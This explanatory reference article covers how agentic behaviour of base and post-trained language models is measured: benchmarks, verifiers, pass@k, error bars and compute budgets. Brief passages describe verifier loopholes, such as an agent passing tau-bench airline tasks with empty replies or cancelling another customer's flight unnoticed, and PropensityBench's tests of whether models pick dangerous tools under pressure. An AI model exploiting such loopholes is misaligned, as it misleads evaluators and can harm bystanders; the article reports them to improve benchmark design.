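# Measuring agentic behaviour in pre-trained language models

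## What is an agent, and what is a pre-trained model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text produces sentences, answers or computer code. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way on software projects.

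Building an agent takes several rounds of training. Developers want to know whether a half-finished model will make a good agent, and users want to know whether a finished agent with high test scores will also do well at their own work. Both questions are about measurement, and the answers depend on the model's stage of training.

### Pre-training and post-training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and about 6.6 bits when p is one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true or useful. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average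 penalty.

Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six openly released models, reports that the largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model it produces is called a base model.

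A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that textbooks sometimes present a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model can follow the word "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. That output is still a good prediction of what a textbook would contain.

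Post-training trains the base model to follow instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, keeps the next-token objective but applies it to instructions paired with good responses. Special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response counts towards the penalty. Since the marker is always followed by a successful response in this data, a successful response becomes the likely continuation.

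Reinforcement learning often comes next. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The scorer can be another model trained on human preferences, or a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this training, gives unit tests (small automatic checks of code) and exact-match checks as examples of such programs. The K2 Team used programmatic environments heavily. From one starting point, they trained five specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model. A last round of supervised fine-tuning fixed the remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent formats.

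Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training, which blurs the line between the two. It continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, with much longer documents. In *K2-Horizon* it covers about 1.9 trillion tokens and already includes records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA recipe in which such records make up 10% of a 500-billion-token mixture, and notes that ordinary pre-training text contains almost none. Other researchers, including Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) in *APTBench*, count everything before post-training as pre-training. A "base model" in 2026 may therefore have trained on many examples of agents using tools, so doing well on an agentic test doesn't show that it learned to do so from web text alone.

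People also use "pre-trained", the P in GPT, more loosely to describe any large language model, including finished chatbots, because all of them have been through pre-training. This reference covers both senses. Below, "base model" always means a model before post-training, with or without mid-training. "Post-trained model" and "agent" refer to models after post-training, except where the text explicitly describes running a base model as an agent.

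### The agent loop

Suppose a user reports that a timer program treats "90m" as 90 seconds. The scaffold, the program around the model, puts this report in the model's input with a description of the available tools, a command line and a text editor. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and then an action, which is a command to search the project for the function that reads durations. The model has only produced text so far. The scaffold extracts the command from that text, runs it, and adds the output, called an observation, to the model's input. Here the observation is a file name and a line number.

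The next action edits the file so that "m" means minutes. The model then issues a command to run the project's tests, and one fails because the function stops reading after the first unit and returns one hour for "1h30m". With this failure now in its input, the model writes a second edit that makes the function read the whole string. The tests pass, and the model issues a command to submit. One complete attempt like this is a run, and the ordered record of its reasoning, actions and observations is a trajectory.

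After submission, a verifier checks whether the run succeeded. For software tasks, it is typically a set of tests, some of which the model may never have seen, that check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. The verifier checks the final state of the environment, regardless of what the model wrote about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says a flight is booked. The run counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the database.

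The chance that an agent makes an error grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps had a 95% chance of going right, and no error could be undone, only about 36% of runs would succeed. Real success rates can be higher because agents can correct some errors, as in the timer example, where a failed test led to the repair of an incomplete first edit. An agent's score therefore depends on both how often it errs and how well it recovers.

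The score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran a small base model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same software tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 22% of the tasks in one and 33% in the other.

### Ability, tendency and potential

An agent that submits its fix without running any tests may be unable to run them. It may be able to, but only do so when the instructions mention it. Or it may be unable to now, but could learn with a little more training. These are claims about ability, tendency and potential, and a single failed run is compatible with all of them.

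*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition of ability from philosophy, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Instructing a post-trained model is a reasonable way to get it to try, but it's much less clear what trying would be for a base model. Chan and colleagues compare testing a base model's reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on guessing patients' gender, where errors reveal little because nobody trained the system for that task. They regard a base model's correct answers, like its errors, as by-products of predicting plausible text.

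That seems right about failures but too strong about successes. A base model that writes a wrong answer may simply have continued the wrong sort of document. But if it repairs hundreds of bugs and the repairs pass the tests, it can repair bugs, whatever it was trained to do. Testers can make failures more informative by choosing the document the model continues. Qin, Huang and colleagues give the base model the first few steps of a competent agent's trajectory, so that more competent steps are the natural continuation.

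Tendency is what a model does when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word "propensity" and show that it needs different mathematics. A standard model of ability gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. At θ = b the chance is 50%, and more ability always helps. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system goes wrong by taking the $10 and a reckless one by chasing the $500. They model this by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill with an ideal band in the middle.

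In safety testing, the difference between ability and tendency can matter more than the score. *PropensityBench* gives models simulated dangerous tools and records whether they choose them under pressure, which is separate from whether they could carry out the harmful act unaided. In ordinary agent tests, tendencies mostly make ability harder to measure. Qin, Huang and colleagues found that some base models submit before changing a single file, a habit that naive scoring would treat as an inability to program.

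A model's potential is what it could do after further training, which can far exceed what it can do now. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro a set of software repairs, with only the task statement to start from. It solved none of them, while the post-trained release solves 80.6%.

A base model's potential depends on the training it later gets, though. The released version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scores 38.8% on those repairs, while the same base model reached 28.5% after a fixed course of fine-tuning that Yu and colleagues applied to three models. Some of that difference may come from the scaffold. Either way, a base model has no single later score to predict, which is one reason researchers often try to predict how several models will rank instead.

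### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they have no consistent relationship, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The table below ranks five of the post-trained models for which Yu and colleagues list scores on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks). Column d gives the difference between each model's two ranks.

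| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rank | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 1 | 78.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 2 | 34.8% | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 3 | 53.9% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6% | 4 | 23.6% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52.0% | 5 | 39.0% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

For n models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Both benchmarks rank the same model first, but their rankings of the other four have little in common. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is higher for these five models, at about 0.76, largely because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so far ahead on both benchmarks. Yu and colleagues emphasise ρ because someone choosing which model to train further mainly needs the order.

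ρ is unreliable when there are few models. Kimi and Nemotron-Ultra are 0.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, which is three tasks out of 500. If those two swapped places, ρ would go from 0.5 to 0.7. A high ρ can also occur by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 27 (more than a fifth) give a ρ of 0.5 or higher against any fixed ordering.

ρ also depends on which models are included. Yu and colleagues list ten models, and over all ten the same two benchmarks have a ρ of about 0.83, because the five missing from the table each rank nearly the same on both. A high ρ is easier to get over models that range from very weak to very strong than over models of similar strength, which are the ones people usually need help choosing between.

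### Three inferences

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from using a base model's test results to predict how good the later agent will be. Studies conflict on whether this works. Yu and colleagues report correlations (ρ) between 0.87 and 0.96 for three such tests across their ten models. Singhal and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tried one of those three tests along with other base-model measures and found that none tracked post-training results closely enough to guide their decisions. A likely reason is that the ten models' later scores differ by more than 40 points, whereas many of the training recipes that Singhal and colleagues had to choose between were only a few points apart.

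Buyers and researchers make a different inference, from an agent's score on one suite of tasks to its performance on another. Kimi's drop from second place to fourth in the table is a small sign that this inference can fail. Some skill at repairing software surely carries over to the command line, but measuring how much, and for which kinds of task, requires data on many models and many suites.

Open-ended work, unlike a task suite, has no verifier. Anthropic points out that a market survey and a scientific report need different standards of completeness, and that experts may disagree about whether either meets its standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

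Chaining these inferences is riskier than making any one of them. Suppose that, across the same group of models, a base-model test correlates with a benchmark at ρ = 0.8, and the benchmark correlates with some measure of everyday usefulness at ρ = 0.8. The correlation between the base-model test and everyday usefulness could still be as low as 0.28.

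## Which tasks are used, and how is success decided?

All three inferences rely on benchmarks. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, each with an environment for the agent to work in and a verifier that checks whether it succeeded. One of the first, AgentBench (2023), combined eight environments, including a command line, a database and a card game. Most of the benchmarks that have replaced it cover only one kind of work.

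### What the agent has to do

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent repairs software. It gets a bug report or feature request from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and a copy of the project from before the fix. It can read and edit files and run commands. Researchers at Princeton built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 Python projects. OpenAI published the Verified subset a year later, after programmers checked which tasks were fair. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has the same design but requires larger code changes and covers more programming languages.

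Most of these problems have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, avoids this by using new tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 113 of them, spread over 91 active projects in five programming languages. Datacurve never submitted its solutions to the projects, and agents have no internet access during a run. The reference solutions are also longer, averaging 668 lines of code by Datacurve's count, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro.

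Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. Every task in *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Examples on Harbor, the platform that distributes the benchmark, include debugging, fixing security holes and assembling proteins for synthesis. Version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), keeps the 89 tasks of version 2.0 but repairs 28 of them.

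OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) tests web research with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks the agent to name a paper, given the conference, a range of years, and the universities where its first and fourth authors were undergraduates. Checking a proposed answer takes minutes, but finding it could mean going through thousands of papers. Because the live web changes and search engines differ, it's hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model. BrowseComp-Plus (2025) keeps 830 of the questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

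The τ-bench family, which the company Sierra started in 2024, tests customer service. The agent has a written policy and a set of functions for reading and changing a shop's or airline's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants. In τ²-bench Telecom the customer can act too, and the agent may have to talk them through changing a setting on their phone. In a newer banking version, described on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, the agent has to search a large, unstructured knowledge base for the rules.

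OSWorld (2024) tests computer use. The agent sees screenshots of a desktop and controls the mouse and keyboard, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a browser setting. OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version from 2025.

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests machine-learning research using 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent gets a dataset, trains a model and submits predictions. The verifier then compares their accuracy with the human competitors' results. Newer tests allow more time and more varied work. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks in engineering, scientific computing and AI research, such as training a weather-forecasting model, with up to 20 hours for each.

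Most of the scores below come from R&D World (2026), which compiled them from developers' own documents. The FrontierSWE score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026. The BrowseComp-Plus score, from the benchmark's release paper, and the τ²-bench score, from OpenAI, are older, and newer models have probably passed them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | High score | Model | Date |
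|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 70.1% | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 114 | 98.7% | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview | by June 2026 |
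| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |

On the original BrowseComp, with the live web, Mythos 5 reached 88.0% working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents.

Small differences between such scores mean little. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish results with little information about the scaffold, prompts or settings. Safeguards can also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Agentpedia reports that its safety filters switched to a fallback model in 20.9% of runs.

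Several of these benchmarks are close to saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task. Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, failing only about 22 of the 500 tasks, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The Terminal-Bench team responded with harder tasks. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scores 83.8% and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points.

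Version 4.0 followed in August 2026, with 66 tasks. The team had dropped eight, two of them because the newest models solved them every time. According to Terminal-Bench, a change in the first digit of the version number now means that agents have to run the tasks again, a change in the second means that stored results need regrading, and a change in the third means that old scores remain valid. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists version 2.1 as archived and gives 71.2% as the best result on version 4.1.

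OSWorld has changed in a similar way. Snorkel AI reports a best result of 44.33% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long workflows, while Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. Most of that difference probably isn't progress, because Snorkel AI counts only complete successes, while Anthropic's figure covers only the offline tasks and is labelled "partial".

### One task, from bug report to verdict

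One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The library lets users combine simple mathematical models into larger ones, and its `separability_matrix` function reports which outputs of a combined model depend on which inputs. When a user combined two straight-line models, the function correctly reported that each output depended only on its own input. But when the user placed this pair inside a larger model, the function reported that both outputs depended on both inputs. The user posted the code that produced the result and wrote that it looked like a bug, but that they might be missing something.

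The agent receives that text and the Astropy code from just before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests the developers wrote for it. The bug is in a helper function that joins two dependency grids into a bigger one. The helper copies the left-hand grid, but where the right-hand part is already a grid, it fills the space with ones, as if everything there depended on everything else. The developers fixed this by changing one value, so that the helper copies the right-hand grid too.

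When the agent submits its changes, an evaluation program applies them to a clean copy of Astropy. It then adds the developers' test file, which includes several nested models, and runs it. Two of the tests fail on the original code and must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. The task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass, with no partial credit.

Nothing else about the run affects the result. An agent that found the faulty line in three steps gets the same credit as one that rewrote the whole function after fifty. A patch would also pass if it handled the nested models in the test file but failed on some other combination.

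### What different verifiers can detect

Tests like Astropy's check whether code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to include. They don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the project's maintainers would want it. Tests that came with an existing fix may also depend on details of that fix, such as the name of a new function, that another good solution wouldn't share. For this reason, DeepSWE's verifiers are written by hand and check what the program does, however it does it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* notes that the agent never sees these verifiers.

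*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in a game-building program where the agent has to make every light in a school start switched on. The agent has to find out for itself that the lights sit in eight folders, each with its own on/off value, and that separate scripts read those values. A verifier then checks the final state of the lights. Success rates on this task ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 models. Other tasks in the benchmark include a simulated play session, because some results, such as a character's health recovering two seconds after an injury, exist only while a program is running.

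A state check works badly when the right result is no change. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should not change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks without reading the rules. They also recommend checking parts of the environment that the task doesn't involve, because otherwise an agent could book the right flight, cancel somebody else's and still pass.

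Neither kind of check shows how the agent reached its result, so a lucky guess counts as much as careful work. Turkel and colleagues measured some of this difference by separating the tools for looking from the tools for editing. On tasks that involved changing objects in the game, runs succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often when the model inspected every relevant object before acting on it than when it inspected none, with the task and the model held fixed. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.2 to 25.7 points), and the comparison doesn't prove that looking first caused the success, but it suggests that two runs with the same verdict can differ in ways that matter for the next task.

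Exact answers are even easier to check, because a program only has to compare two pieces of text. Most problems come from differences in wording. A strict comparison rejects "three" when the stored answer is "3". A looser comparison that searches the reply for the stored answer may accept "not Paris" for "Paris", or a reply that lists every possible city. BrowseComp-Plus therefore uses a language model to judge whether the reply and the stored answer agree. An agent that guessed the right paper from its title still gets full marks.

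Some machine-learning tasks, such as weather forecasting, have no known best answer to compare the result with. The verifier measures how good the result is, for example by calculating its error on data that the agent hasn't seen. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, this score can reflect partial progress, but it covers only the chosen quantity, so a forecasting model could score well and still be too slow to use.

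For documents such as legal memos, benchmark builders often write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and have a language model grade each item. Artificial Analysis uses this method for a legal benchmark of 120 private tasks, with a panel of three judges. A rubric can cover things no program could check, such as whether a memo identifies the main weakness in a client's case, but it can miss faults that its writers didn't anticipate. The current version of the legal benchmark gives no credit to a memo that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every item. The judges also make mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring their accuracy and consistency before relying on them.

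The alternative is to compare two pieces of work and say which is better. Many such comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with spreadsheets, presentations and memos:

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
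|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.3, but this overstates the disagreement because the three middle rubric scores are almost equal. Still, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are 0.3 points apart on the rubric, while their Elo ratings imply that Opus 5.5 would win about 68% of direct comparisons. The comparisons evidently reflect something that the rubric doesn't measure. It could be better analysis or just better formatting, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

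Human judges can assess almost anything, including faults nobody foresaw, but they are slow and expensive. Their judgements can also be much harsher than a benchmark score. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

### Which tasks get left out

A benchmark can include only tasks that its verifier can check. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. This filter excludes discussions about how to redesign a confusing feature and problems that the developers decided not to fix, because neither has such a test.

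OpenAI narrowed the range of tasks again when it selected the Verified subset. Programmers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 38% because the description was too vague, and many because the tests might reject a valid solution. In all, OpenAI filtered out 68%. This made the scores fairer, since an agent shouldn't fail for not guessing what a hidden test requires. But vague descriptions are common in real projects, and working out what the person meant is part of a programmer's job.

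Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the same process for everyday requests in *LiveAgentBench*. They collected questions from forums and social media because they wanted tasks that people really have. Most were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had one short answer that wouldn't change over time. To give an invented example, a question about which laptop to buy might become a question about which of five laptops is lightest. The team compared each new version with the original and rebuilt it if more than half of the required abilities and environments no longer matched. That check can confirm that both versions need a web browser and some reasoning, but it isn't designed to detect that the agent no longer has to decide what makes a laptop good.

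Ease of checking also affects which subjects a benchmark covers. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, set out to test the routine work that companies need and began with file handling, text search, spreadsheets and databases, partly because such tasks are "easier to validate". This preference is reasonable, because having experts read all the results would be impractical. Roig's standard test involves 4,560 items per model, and Turkel and colleagues ran 84 tasks 16 times on each of 13 models, a total of 17,472 runs.

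Checkable tasks can be hard and varied. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has verifiers for mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores, and some FrontierSWE tasks would be serious projects for a team of people. In each case, somebody could describe a good result in advance, precisely enough for a program to check it. Everything the agent needs is also either in the environment or on the web. τ-bench is a partial exception because the agent has to ask simulated customers questions, but each customer follows a script with a known right outcome. Hardly any tasks require the agent to choose which problem is worth solving, or to work for someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

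Choosing tasks that can be scored automatically probably makes agents look better than they would on a random sample of work. Reinforcement learning needs automatic scoring too, so the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train agents on. Some newer benchmarks try to correct for this. FrontierCode grades a change by whether a project's maintainer would accept it, and Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on version 2.0, far below the scores that earlier models reached on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder, though, so the gap doesn't show how much agents benefit on SWE-bench from only having to pass tests.

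## How are repeated runs turned into scores?

Running the same agent on the same task twice often gives different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python library for building websites. Two runs of one model began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, and its repair passed the tests.

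This happened at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens, and at 0 it should always pick the most probable one. But tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the server is processing, sometimes change which token ranks highest.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points, measured once, could therefore be due to chance.

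Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the total score does. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on the same 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because gains on some cases largely offset losses on others.

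### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The chance that a single run succeeds is called pass@1, and the estimate is c/n. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. The standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all the groups of k runs that one could pick from the n. Of these groups, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes.

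An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass@1 of 6/8, or 0.75. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four runs from the eight. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. Fifteen of the groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

Calculating pass^4 as 0.75 to the fourth power, or 0.32, gives too high an answer on average, because 0.75 is only an estimate and raising it to a power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Counting groups avoids that bias, but the result is still an estimate. If the agent's true chance of success were 0.75, about one in 256 sets of four runs would fail completely, despite the pass@4 of 1.

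A benchmark reports the average of these figures over its tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 of 50% can differ on the other figures. If one solves the same half of the tasks every time, its pass@4 and pass^4 are also 50%. If the other has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) and found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. So it nearly always solved some tasks, hardly ever solved many others, and solved the rest on some runs but not on others.

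pass@k is useful for finding out whether a task is within an agent's reach. It also predicts practical success when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer has five candidate repairs and a reliable set of tests. It's a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds, because the customer gets whatever the first run does. pass^k, which the developers of τ-bench introduced for customer service, shows whether people can rely on the agent. It is a demanding measure: an agent with a 95% chance on every task has a pass^8 of only 66%.

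*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. If p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed at a task, the agent's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail. The agent with six successes in eight gets 0.25. Because an agent that always fails gets 1, consistency means little without the success rate. Across 15 models released over about two years, with five runs per task, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

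### How large a difference has to be

More runs can't remove all the uncertainty in a score. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its builders could have chosen, and another sample would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to allow for this. For a score p on n tasks, with one run each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. A score of 80% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and by about 8.3 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

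With K runs per task, the square of the standard error becomes

SE² = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

Here V_tasks is the variance in the chance of success across tasks, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the V_runs term. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, four runs halve SE², but even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds, leaving the interval more than half as wide.

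*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that someone who cares only about the particular tasks in a benchmark can ignore the effect of which tasks were chosen. For claims limited to those tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark to give an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. Most people want to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, which also requires enough tasks.

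Comparing two agents task by task helps, because tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, give a simple lower limit for such comparisons, when each agent has one run per task. Only the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't can separate them. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss. Five tosses out of five for the same agent, whichever it is, would happen by chance 6.3% of the time, and six out of six 3.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the lead must therefore be at least six tasks, or 6/n:

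| Number of tasks | Smallest gap that can count |
|---|---|
| 48 | 12.5 points |
| 89 | 6.7 points |
| 500 | 1.2 points |

These are best cases, in which the weaker agent solves nothing that the stronger one misses. In practice, the gap must be larger to be detected. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, estimate that their test would detect a gap of about 6.3 points on SWE-bench Verified 80% of the time. In September 2026, the top ten agents on the benchmark's own leaderboard were within 3.6 points of each other. No pair differed significantly, so a buyer can learn very little from their order. These agents scored well below the best results that developers report themselves.

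Claude Fable 5's lead of 4.9 points over Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would also be too small to count if each had run only once per task. That leaderboard requires at least five runs per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), and DeepSWE uses four. More runs would be better but are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of 21,730 runs on one multi-benchmark leaderboard at about $40,000. At that price, running two agents nine times each on SWE-bench Verified would cost about $17,000.

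### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail result can discard information that the verifier already has. One Terminal-Bench task is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether the time is below a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this kind with tests that printed the measurement. On a task about investment portfolios, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster.

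They propose this score for such tasks:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the agent's result, J_base is a weak baseline's result, and J_ref is a good reference solution's result. If the reference doubles the baseline's speed and the agent quadruples it, the agent scores 2. Scores can't go below 0 or above 3, which stops one extreme result from dominating the average.

A graded score helps most when many agents beat the reference. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten models tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human, but the graded score separated them into three groups. On MLE-bench, where pass-or-fail scoring already separated the best models, the graded score did slightly worse.

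When a task has many requirements, partial credit is often the share of them that the agent met. A score from a single run is still unreliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A score of 0.80 also doesn't mean the work was 80% as useful as a complete job, since an expense claim with one missing field may not get paid.

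### Budgets and cost

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. They may limit its steps, tokens, time or cost, and their choice of limit can change which agent looks best. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in three-dimensional scenes, compares limits from 10 to 150 steps. From the lowest limit to the highest, agents' overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and their ranking changed.

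In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 points. On SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, where the highest usual limits were already about 16 million and 7.3 million tokens, going beyond them added only 0.3 and 1.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit is raised from 1 million tokens. Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a low limit can hide progress.

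McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. The scores therefore partly measure the benefit of repeated attempts, and are closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

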